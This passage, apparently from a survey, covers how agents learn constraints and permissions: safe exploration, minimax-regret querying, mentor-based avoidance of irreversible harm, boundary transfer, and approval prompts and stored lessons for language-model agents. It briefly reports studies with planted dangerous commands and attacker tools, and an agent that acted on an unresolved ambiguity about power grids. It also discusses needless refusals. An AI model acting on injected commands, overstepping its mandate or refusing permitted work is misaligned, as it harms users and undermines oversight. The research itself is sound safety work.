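An agent without a cautious policy may have to break the limit while it finds one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the total violation. All the violations occur in an initial estimation phase, when the agent knows least, and with high probability every later policy is safe. If that phase lasted 500 episodes and each could exceed the limit by at most 2 points, the total would be at most 1,000 points, however long the agent explored afterwards. That may be acceptable if the harm is minor, such as wasted electricity.

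A model trained only on safe runs can also rate unsafe actions as likely, because it has never seen any. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, found this problem in a model trained to reproduce useful skills. They added runs labelled as unsafe, which someone has to supply, and trained the model to make those actions improbable. On robot grasping tasks inspired by the game Operation, this raised the success rate and reduced violations.

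### Exploring to learn an expert's constraints

An agent may also explore to learn which constraints an expert obeys. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) considers an agent that does not know where its actions lead. Each time it visits a state, it observes what its action does and what the expert would have done there. The possible error in its estimate of an action's cost shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried that action.

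Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses this error as a reward, so the agent goes where it has most to learn. Their second, PCSE, considers only policies that might still be optimal, so it spends less time on states that no good policy would visit.

With high probability, both algorithms recover the whole set of cost functions that could explain the expert, to within an error of ε. Every true candidate has a close match among the learned ones, and every learned one has a close match among the true candidates. For BEAR, the number of samples is at most of the order of

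$$\frac{\sigma^{2}SA}{(1-\gamma)^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The factor σ grows when the smallest difference in reward between the expert's behaviour and an alternative shrinks. If that difference is ten times smaller, the bound is about 100 times larger. Since σ also contains 1/(1 − γ)², raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by roughly a million. PCSE's bound is never larger than BEAR's and can be much smaller.

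The guarantee covers the accuracy of the result but does not limit violations during exploration. PCSE even steers the agent towards high-reward states, because undiscovered constraints are likely to be there. This kind of exploration belongs in a simulator, or where a violation does no harm.

On four small grids, PCSE needed fewer samples than the five other exploration strategies tested. But on two of the grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the real ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's best route.

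Every sample in this method includes the expert's choice, so an expert has to be available wherever the agent goes. That is easy if the expert is a computer program, but an agent that has to interrupt a person must choose its questions more carefully.

### Which side effects to ask about

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, describe a robot that has to switch something off in another room. The user has told the robot that it may change some features of the building and must not change others, but has not mentioned the rest. The robot assumes it must not change the unmentioned features until the user says otherwise.

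The quickest route would dirty a carpet. A second requires moving a box and opening a closed door, and a slower third goes around the boxes and through the same door. To decide what to ask about, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature. That plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. The robot then plans again as if it could not change the carpet, and the new plan involves the door and a box. It repeats this with different combinations of features ruled out until no new feature appears. One box and one door appear in no plan, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

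If the robot may ask only once, about at most k features, it picks the question q with the smallest *maximum regret*:

$$\mathrm{MR}(q)=\max_{\pi'}\Big[V(\pi')-V\big(\pi^{*}_{q\,\cap\,F(\pi')}\big)\Big]$$

Here π′ is any plan that changes at most k unknown features, F(π′) is the set of features it changes, and V is the value of a plan. The last term is the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features except those in both q and F(π′). The formula gives the most the robot could lose by asking q instead of a better question.

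In a simplified version with one box, suppose the carpet route takes 4 minutes, the door route takes 6 minutes if the box is moved and 7 if it isn't, and a route already known to be safe takes 12.

| Question about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the door is allowed | 12 − 7 = 5 minutes |
| Door | The carpet is allowed | 12 − 4 = 8 minutes |
| Box | The carpet is allowed | 12 − 4 = 8 minutes |
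| Carpet and door | The door and box are allowed, but not the carpet | 7 − 6 = 1 minute |
| Carpet and box | The door and box are allowed, but not the carpet | 12 − 6 = 6 minutes |
| Door and box | The carpet is allowed | 12 − 4 = 8 minutes |

The robot should ask about the carpet if it can ask about only one feature, and about the carpet and the door if it can ask about two. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method that built the question step by step did nearly as well on short questions but fell behind on longer ones.

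The method assumes that the robot knows what its actions will do and that an answer about one feature gives no information about another. A badly chosen question can waste time but does not make the robot less safe, because every feature stays locked until the user clears it. If the robot has no safe plan to begin with, it needs a different strategy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* describes one in which the robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

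### Choosing a question by the errors it would remove

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but an agent that has probabilities for the possible limits can use them to estimate how many future errors each answer would prevent. Suppose the office expects to need ten items at $95, six at $140, two at $190 and one at $450. Suppose also that the limit is equally likely to be $80, $100, $150, $200 or $500, as it would be if past purchases depended only on what the office needed. If a violation is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the agent refuses everything above $80, and on average 12.6 of those refusals are mistakes.

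| "May I spend …?" | Chance of a yes | Orders a yes would allow | Needless refusals removed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 80% | 10 | 8.0 |
| $140 | 60% | 16 | 9.6 |
| $190 | 40% | 18 | 7.2 |
| $450 | 20% | 19 | 3.8 |

The agent needs toner for $95, but its best first question is whether it may spend $140. If the answer is yes, it may also buy the toner. If the answer is no, the limit must be $80 or $100, and asking about $95 shows which.

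If the past purchases were random draws from what the manager allows, high limits are much less likely. Asking about a $95 purchase then removes 2.8 needless refusals on average, while asking about a $140 purchase removes only 0.6, so the agent should ask about the $95 toner. If the agent would otherwise take some doubtful actions rather than refuse them all, it should also count the violations that a "no" from the manager would prevent, weighted by their harm.

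### When a mistake cannot be undone

Trial is unacceptable when one failure would do serious, irreparable harm, as emailing the payroll file to a stranger would. Sometimes the agent can make a trial reversible, for instance by saving an email as a draft or moving a file to the bin instead of deleting it. Otherwise it should use a simulator or ask.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't tell them apart and can't undo its choice has no strategy that guarantees a good result. If it can ask a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the current situation, it doesn't have to try an action to find out which is better.

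But being able to ask a mentor does not always keep an agent safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to learn about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In the proof's construction with L = 1, each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of causing catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole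 run is only about 1 in 77,000.

Two further assumptions make success possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a family that the agent knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with a finite VC dimension when situations are not too concentrated. The other assumption is *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^{m}(s))-\mu(s,\pi^{m}(s'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

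Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in situation s. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation s′, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. Before taking an action, it compares the current situation with earlier ones in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, it asks for help again. It also asks occasionally at random to keep improving the policy. As the planned run gets longer, both the added risk of catastrophe and the average rate of questions approach zero.

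The 2025 paper extends this result to tasks in which each action affects later situations, some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The average number of questions per step therefore falls as T^{−1/(2n+2)}, and the average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor falls at about the same rate. The table ignores constant factors, so its middle column shows only the trend.

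| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | How much longer the run must be to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

With ten features, the agent's questions hardly become less frequent over time. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also needs a mentor who is always available, and it is guaranteed only to do almost as well as that mentor.

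Recognizing unfamiliar situations may be the hardest requirement. Suppose the manager has told the agent to delete several old documents from a folder that also contains a signed contract. If the agent measures distance by file type and date, the contract is close to the other documents, and the agent deletes it without asking. The guarantee applies only if the agent's distance measure puts the contract far from the files it has already asked about.

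## Using a learned boundary in a new task or with a different agent

Teaching an agent a boundary through demonstrations, corrections and answers takes people's time, so they will want to reuse the boundary for other tasks and with other agents. But a boundary that causes no trouble where the agent learned it can be too loose or too tight elsewhere. For example, the office's owners might copy the agent's limits to a new second branch that buys different things from different suppliers.

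### A price or a prohibition

A learned penalty, unlike a hard constraint, can fail when a forbidden option becomes more attractive, as when the discount website cut its price for toner. It can also fail when only the permitted option gets worse. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 points but passes through a forbidden state, so the expert takes the second shortest, which earns 9. A penalty of 1.1 explains this choice because it lowers the shortest path's total to 8.9. But if roadworks reduce the second path's reward to 8.8, the agent will go through the forbidden state.

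The demonstration shows only that the penalty must be greater than 1, so a designer could choose a much larger one. A penalty of 5 would work until the second path earned less than 5 points. But the designer would be guessing the size, and a large penalty would be a bad guess if the expert was making a trade-off. Suppose the shortest path crosses a toll bridge, and the toll is worth 1.5 points to the expert. If the second path's reward drops to 2, the expert will pay the toll and earn 8.5 points after subtracting it. An agent that learned a constraint would still avoid the bridge and earn 2 points, 6.5 fewer than the expert.

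Demonstrations with higher stakes help separate the two cases. An expert who still takes the second path when it earns only 2 points assigns the state a penalty of at least 8, and one who switches to the shortest path assigns it a penalty of at most 8. No number of demonstrations can show that the penalty is infinite, so it is quicker to ask whether the expert would ever enter the state. A penalty suits a limit that people relax when enough is at stake, such as a preference for cheap delivery, but not the ban on emailing the payroll file to strangers.

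A single penalty can't represent some limits on averages across tasks. Suppose the manager lets supplier B have at most half of the orders. For stationery, B is $10 an order cheaper, so a thrifty buyer sends it exactly half. Only a penalty of $10 an order explains this, because the buyer would send B every order if the penalty were smaller and none if it were larger. For furniture, B is $20 an order cheaper and the buyer again sends it half, so the penalty has to be $20. Lindner and colleagues prove that a penalty shared between tasks may not exist even when the learner knows the reward for each task. The agent should instead carry over the limit itself, that B gets at most half of the orders, and work out a new penalty for each task.

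### Boundaries that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

Suppose an office has $1,000 to spend each month, and a courier bill of up to $100 arrives on the last day. A careful buyer never spends more than $900 before then. A learner that sees only the buyer's behaviour will put the limit at $900, although the actual limit is $1,000 and the buyer is leaving room for the courier bill. If the learner applies the $900 limit at other branches with the same budget, it will be too high where the courier bill can reach $200, since the buyer there should stop at $800, and too low where there are no couriers and the buyer can spend the full $1,000.

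*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that constraint inference has this problem in general. As with the car heading for a wall at 100 km/h, safe demonstrations cannot distinguish failure states from states in which failure has become unavoidable, because an expert who never fails avoids both. Together, these states make up the *backward reachable tube*.

The learner compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state, and the best classifier gives state s the score

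$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{agent}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is the frequency of visits. The unconstrained agent acts with some randomness, so it visits every state now and then. If the expert does the same everywhere outside the tube, the score is infinite inside the tube and finite elsewhere. A safe state that happens to be missing from the demonstrations also gets an infinite score, so gaps in the data make the region larger still.

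The researchers tested this with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle while disturbances pushed them off course. One could adjust its speed and turn about twice as sharply as the other. The learner received about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starting points and goals. It inferred a region close to the obstacle for the agile car and a larger region for the other car. Both resembled the tubes that a numerical solver calculated from the true obstacle. Much of the earlier work on constraint inference used agile systems, which can turn away at the last moment, so the learned region looked like the obstacle.

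A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h). A learner trained on demonstrations from this car will infer that a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s must stay at least 25 metres from a wall.

| Vehicle that reuses the boundary | Braking | Distance it needs at 20 m/s | A 25-metre boundary is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded van | 4 m/s² | 50 m | Too loose |
| The demonstrator's car | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Right |
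| Sports car | 10 m/s² | 20 m | Too tight |

If the van only checks whether it has reached the boundary, it will start braking 25 metres from the wall and hit it at about 14 m/s. It can avoid this by treating the learned region as an obstacle and planning ahead based on its own braking ability, so that it never reaches a state where entering the region is unavoidable. At 20 m/s, this keeps it 50 metres from the wall, the same distance it would keep if it had planned around the wall itself.

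The paper argues that a moderately agile system's boundary would make a less agile one too cautious even with such planning, but its assumptions imply otherwise. It assumes that the less agile system's tube contains the more agile system's. A van that can stay out of its own tube forever can therefore also stay out of the car's, so the car's boundary would not make it too cautious. The paper did not test any of these transfers experimentally.

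Planning ahead does not help in the other direction, when a sports car uses the van's boundary. The car has to stay at least 50 metres from the wall, although 20 would be enough. If it starts 30 metres away at 20 m/s, it is already in the forbidden region, and no policy can satisfy the limit.

One proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learn a forbidden region from each, and forbid only what all the regions share. For the van, the car and the sports car, the shared region is the last 20 metres at 20 m/s, which the sports car's demonstrations would have shown on their own. The method helps more when each system is better at something different, such as when one brakes hard and another turns sharply. But the shared region forbids less than most of the individual regions, so a new agent that does not plan ahead is in more danger.

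Demonstrations on many systems take a lot of effort to collect. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed to learn rewards by choosing which dynamics to collect them under. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then picks the one expected to most reduce the remaining uncertainty. The rate in their guarantee does not depend on the number of dynamics available. The same approach might work for learning constraints.

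### Features that only accompanied the limit

An agent can also learn the wrong condition when two conditions always occur together in its examples. Suppose the manager forbids orders above $100, and in the first office supplier B sells all the items above that price and nothing else. The examples then fit the rule "never order from B" as well as they fit the price limit. If B sells pens at the new branch and supplier A sells $300 chairs, an agent that learned the supplier rule will refuse the pens and buy the chairs.

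The mistake may be very hard to notice in the office where the agent learned the rule. Suppose the two rules disagree about 5% of the orders there. If the agent sees the manager's answers to 20 random orders, there is a 36% chance that none of them distinguishes the rules. An agent that then picks the wrong rule will misjudge only 5% of the orders in that office, but if the rules disagree about half of the orders at the new branch, it will misjudge half of them.

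Simulated tests often fail to reveal this kind of mistake. Five of the ten constraints for simulated robots listed in the survey are limits on a single coordinate, such as "no further back than −3". If that limit is there because of a wall at −3, it becomes useless if the wall is moved, whereas a minimum distance from the wall would still apply. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) includes a test in which a robot learned to keep its distance from one wall and then followed a new wall without a collision.

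A distance can be an accidental feature too, because the right gap between cars depends on their speed. Suppose careful drivers stay two seconds behind the car in front, but all the recordings come from traffic moving at 10 m/s, so the learner sees only gaps of 20 metres. At 5 m/s, 10 metres would be enough, and at 40 m/s the drivers would leave 80. A two-second rule is better, although it still assumes ordinary brakes. The rule "always be able to stop in time" would suit the van and the sports car as well, provided each used its own stopping distance.

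### When actions have different effects

An agent may need a new policy in a new environment even when its learned boundary is still correct. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) note that a policy that met its constraints in training may easily violate them in a real environment that behaves differently. For example, a robot that has learned to pass ten centimetres from a vase may slide into it on a polished floor, even though the vase and the boundary around it have not moved. Their algorithm trains a policy to meet its constraints despite uncertainty about how the environment will behave.

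A learner can infer the wrong boundary if it misunderstands the dynamics, meaning what the expert's actions would do. Suppose the demonstrator stays 25 metres from walls because its car needs that distance to brake. A learner that assumes the car can stop instantly will instead infer a rule about keeping 25 metres from walls. For reward learning, Skalse and Abate (2023) found in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that none of the standard models of expert behaviour is robust to a mistake about the dynamics.

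*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) handles differences between training and deployment by adding an opponent. The opponent's interference stands in for the unknown change in dynamics, and the agent learns a policy that stays safe despite it. The learner then adjusts the constraints to make the agent's behaviour better match the demonstrations.

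In the braking example, an opponent that could reduce the car's braking from 8 to 4 m/s² would teach the car to stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. That distance is safe for any braking rate in this range, though needlessly cautious when the brakes are good. It is too short on ice, where a car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 100 metres.

According to the survey, the method outperformed its rivals on three simulated robots with random, partly random and adversarial noise in their movements. It does not cover changes in the reward. Researchers have done little to test whether learned constraints carry over to real machines, according to the survey.

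### Turning a learned constraint into a safety filter

Another approach puts the boundary in a separate program that corrects the agent's actions. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, build such a filter from demonstrations. It leaves an action alone if the action is safe, and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. To decide, it uses a *control barrier function* B, which is positive in states where the system can stay safe and negative in unsafe ones. Every control u must satisfy

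$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha B(x)\ \ge\ 0$$

Here x is the state, and f and g describe how the system moves. The first term is the rate at which B changes, so B may fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If B is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second, a robot 3 metres away may approach at up to 3 m/s, and a robot half a metre away at up to 0.5 m/s. Because the speed limit shrinks with the distance, the robot never reaches the obstacle.

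The learner starts with a controller that is designed to reach the goal without considering safety. It runs this controller with the current filter, compares the resulting runs with the expert's, and raises the danger score of states that the expert avoided. After several rounds, it uses the scores to label new runs as safe or unsafe and trains a neural network for B on those labels. The table gives the percentage of test runs that ended in a collision or other failure, followed by the percentage that reached the goal. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

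| Simulated system | Learned constraint | True safety labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0.0 |

On the first three systems, the learned constraint worked almost as well as the true labels. The quadrotor still crashed in about one run in six, partly because of a shortcut that saved training time. Without the shortcut, it crashed in 9.3% of runs and succeeded in 87.6%. The results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems, so anyone building a filter for a new system would need test data to choose its value.

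This kind of filter suits new tasks on the same machine because it can correct whatever controller the new task uses. But it also keeps any errors caused by gaps in the demonstrations. In the expert demonstrations, the free-moving robot stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the learner marked the empty space further out as forbidden too. If a new task's goal were there, the filter might block the robot from reaching it.

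Designers have to rebuild the filter for a different machine. They need to know the new machine's f and g, and Yang and Sibai did not test what happens when these change. They also need new safety labels, because the old ones reflect the old machine's tube. If a van's filter were trained on a car's labels, it would treat 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s as safe, although the van needs 50 metres to stop. The designers would first have to work out which states leave the van unable to avoid the learned region, then train the filter on labels based on those states.

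### How much change a boundary can survive

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on how much performance a reward learner can lose when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The limit depends on the distance between the two dynamics, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each next state. If a robot slips on 5% of its moves on the old floor and 10% on the new one, and otherwise moves as intended, the probabilities of slipping and of moving as intended each change by 0.05, so the distance is 0.10.

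For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues bound the loss that comes from forbidding too much. Under their assumptions, the loss in the new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\tfrac12\,d^{2}\sin^{2}\theta,\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\right\}$$

where d is the error in the learned cost, θ is the largest angle between the old and new dynamics, and η and σ_R are constants. The first term multiplies the error by the change in dynamics, so an accurate constraint can survive a large change, while a rough one can survive only a small one. In the second term, ε₁ is the loss when the agent pursues the new reward under the old dynamics. Designers can therefore look for part of the trouble before moving the agent, by trying the new task in the old environment. The bound assumes that the true limit is the same in both places and that the agent explores every permitted state.

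### What to check before reusing a boundary

1. **Check that the limit still applies.** If a different manager sets the rules at the new branch, the old boundary is only a first guess, and the agent should learn the limit again.
2. **Compare what the actions do.** Measure stopping distances, slips or delays in harmless trials. If the new agent is at least as capable in every respect, the old boundary may be too tight, and a few demonstrations from the new agent near its edge will show by how much. If the new agent is worse at anything, have it plan ahead with its own measured abilities, and keep a wide margin until those measurements are available.
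3. **Look for features that have changed.** List values outside the old range and features that used to go together but no longer do. For each one, collect a permitted and a forbidden example that differ only in that respect.
4. **Compare the rewards.** Keep the constraint and train a new policy. If obeying the limit now costs much more than it did in the demonstrations, ask whether the person would still insist on it.
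5. **Start again when the old boundary no longer fits.** This is the case when the new agent's states have no counterpart in the old data, or when people who know the limit repeatedly do things the boundary forbids or refuse things it permits.

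## Teaching permissions to language-model agents

A language model given the office job has already learned that wine is not stationery, that payroll files are confidential, and that most offices limit what staff can spend. The manager still has to specify the $100 limit, but one sentence, "office supplies up to $100 an order", can replace a whole set of teaching examples. That sentence leaves unclear whether a $60 desk lamp is an office supply, or whether two $70 orders on the same afternoon break the limit.

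Examples still help with gaps like these. The manager can put them in the model's prompt, where they last for one session and are easy to inspect and delete. The agent can keep them in a memory that it searches before each task, which works only if the search finds the right example. Or the developer can train the model on them, which affects every user's tasks and is hard to undo.

### Predicting the user's next decision

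In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested putting examples in the prompt. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant, which asked to share their data with various tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. The prediction test used only the "always" and "never" answers of the 181 participants who gave enough of them. That left 7,563 decisions, of which 69% were "always".

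The prompt described a participant's age, education, and attitudes to privacy and AI, then listed some of their past decisions, each with the request, the tool and the data involved. OpenAI's o3-mini predicted the participant's other decisions with 84.4% accuracy. A second method, which did not use the language model, predicted each decision from those of participants who had made similar choices and reached 83.3%. Adding the second method's most confident predictions to the prompt as further examples gave 85.1%. The table shows how the errors of this combined version fell as the prompt included more of each participant's past decisions.

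| Past requests in the prompt | Refused data the model would share | Permitted data the model would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

With no history, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had shared everything. Its general knowledge was still useful, because it overrode only 30.6% of refusals, while sharing everything would have overridden all of them. One to four past requests raised accuracy to 77.7%, mostly because needless refusals fell by 13 points. Wrongful sharing fell by only five. At least by these rates, an agent with a short history is therefore more likely to share too much than too little.

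With the full history, about 7% of the model's decisions to share were wrong. Under the decision rule from the section on caution, that average risk is acceptable only if wrongly sharing something is less than about 13 times as bad as withholding it needlessly. That may be true of a film preference, but hardly of a bank password. Participants also disagreed most about the most sensitive data. They split almost evenly on account credentials and driver's licence numbers but nearly all agreed on music listening history, so other people's choices are least helpful where a mistake would do the most harm.

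The agent could act only on confident predictions and ask about everything else. The combined version would then be 94.4% accurate, but it would cover only 26% of decisions. The similar-users method alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27% of decisions, while the language model using only the participant's history reached 89.9% on 19%. The language model's stated confidence was therefore a poor way to choose which predictions to act on. But the similar-users method can't predict anything about a kind of data that nobody in the records has been asked to share.

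People whose choices varied between areas of life were the hardest to predict. One participant was generally willing to share smart-home, travel and health data but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social media. The model's accuracy for this person was 49%, no better than a coin toss. Even a long history is weak evidence about what someone would allow with their bank data if it consists mostly of travel bookings. The test also left out hesitant answers, although participants chose "always" or "never" less than half the time when a task really needed the data.

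### What an approval is worth

A model that predicts clicks perfectly will also repeat the user's mistakes. In a quarter of Wu and colleagues' questions, the assistant asked for data the task did not need. Participants who wrongly believed the data was necessary shared it 78% of the time, and those who recognized that it was unnecessary still shared it 38% of the time.

Approval prompts in real products have the same problem. In the experiment with planted commands that Anthropic commissioned, only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command.

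This gives a rough idea of how much an agent can learn from a click. Suppose an action is as likely to be forbidden as permitted, and a user approves 97% of permitted actions (the overall approval rate in Claude Code) and, like the testers, 86.4% of forbidden ones. One approval then raises the chance that the action is permitted from 50% to only 53%. Five raise it to 64%, and that assumes the user judged each one afresh. Late in a session, when testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands, five approvals raise it to 53%. A single refusal tells the agent much more, because it raises the chance that the action is forbidden from 50% to 82%. (The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful.)

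Approvals are better evidence when people are paying attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. So an approved plan is probably a better guide to what someone wants than fifty approved commands. A rejected plan is harder to interpret, since the user may have thought it was clumsy rather than improper.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle these prompts. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. An agent should therefore give more weight to the approval of a deletion than to the latest of many approvals to read files,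 though the deletion approval still covers only what the user saw.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. They also want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If a user presses "no" when an agent tries to delete a file, that response doesn't indicate whether the agent should choose a different file or stop deleting things.

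### Rules that users write themselves

The agent could ask the user to write down a limit instead of guessing it from clicks. Claude Code lets people write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had written at least one. Many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python or Node, general programming tools that can do almost anything on the computer. Someone who writes such a rule to stop prompts about a test script probably doesn't mean to let the agent delete a database, but the rule allows that too. Claude Code's automatic checker therefore does not apply such broad rules.

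Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested written rules with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven that overstepped. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

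The rule-writers stopped 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. The difference between the rule-writers and the people who decided on every action is statistically reliable, but the difference between the rule-writers and those with the automatic reviewer is not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

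Most participants had postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts came, they approved most of the unrequested actions:

| Unrequested action | Approved when deciding on everything | Approved with an automatic reviewer | Approved after writing an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
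| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of this difference arises because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so did not see a prompt for those actions. Counting their 31 automatic refusals as decisions lowers the last figure from 67% to 58%, which is still well above 40%. Yan's data do not show why writing a rule made people more lenient. Perhaps they felt that writing one had already dealt with the risk.

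When the agent follows an "ask" rule and the user approves travel insurance, the user has authorized that purchase, even though it was not part of the original request. But the agent should not conclude that it may buy insurance on the next trip without asking, because the user's rule was to be asked. The agent could learn where the boundary was only from the 26 "allow" and "never" rules.

### Storing lessons after failures

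Agents can also learn from what happened after an action instead of from whether somebody approved it. In *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second model reads the record of each finished task, together with feedback on whether the outcome was safe and successful. It can then add lessons to the agent's memory, its list of permission lessons or its general instructions. In later tasks, the agent retrieves the lessons that seem relevant.

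A permission lesson must describe a reusable boundary without naming the specific task, tool or recipient. It must also include "benign exemptions", similar actions that remain allowed, so that the agent does not respond to one failure by refusing all similar actions. For the office agent, a lesson might be: "A supplier's message that an order is urgent does not authorize the order. If the manager has already approved it, go ahead, whatever the supplier wrote." Without the second sentence, the agent might refuse every order a supplier marked as urgent.

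One of the recorded failures began with a report of power cuts in a city's northern sector. The agent noted that it could not tell which of three power grids served that sector, then picked one and tried to restore its power. The second model stored a lesson in the general memory that noticing an ambiguity does not resolve it. Before changing critical infrastructure, the agent should look for more information, ask the user, or offer a plan that changes nothing. The last option gives the agent something useful to do instead of refusing.

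Over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, an agent that updated its lessons had an unsafe outcome in 18.0% of them, compared with 28.4% for the same system with fixed initial instructions. Its task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2%. Periodically retraining the separate model that checks for danger lowered unsafe outcomes further, to 14.0%.

The lessons did not help everywhere. Cheng and colleagues froze them and tested the agent on 300 new tasks:

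| New tasks | Lessons | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with an attacker's tool present | Initial version | 20% | 2% |
| 200 with an attacker's tool present | After learning | 0% | 86.5% |
| 100 without a deliberate attack | Initial version | 17% | 73% |
| 100 without a deliberate attack | After learning | 23% | 67% |

The decline on the last 100 tasks is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of improvement there. Attacks in this test resemble one another, so a lesson from one can prevent the next, while ordinary mistakes are more varied. The system also updates several kinds of instructions at once, so the results do not show how much the permission lessons contributed. It learns from a benchmark that grades every task, but an office agent would rarely get such clear feedback. If it learned from a manager's approval clicks instead, it would store the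 manager's oversights as lessons.

### Working out what a task needs

An agent can also narrow its permissions without evidence about the user's wishes, by working out which tools the task requires. This follows the security principle of *least privilege*, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its current job.

Records of past runs are a poor guide to need, because agents often use tools they could do without. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure need by experiment instead. They run a task in a sandbox, a test environment that they can reset after each attempt, and take tools away to see whether the agent still succeeds. With the other tools held fixed, the necessity of tool t is

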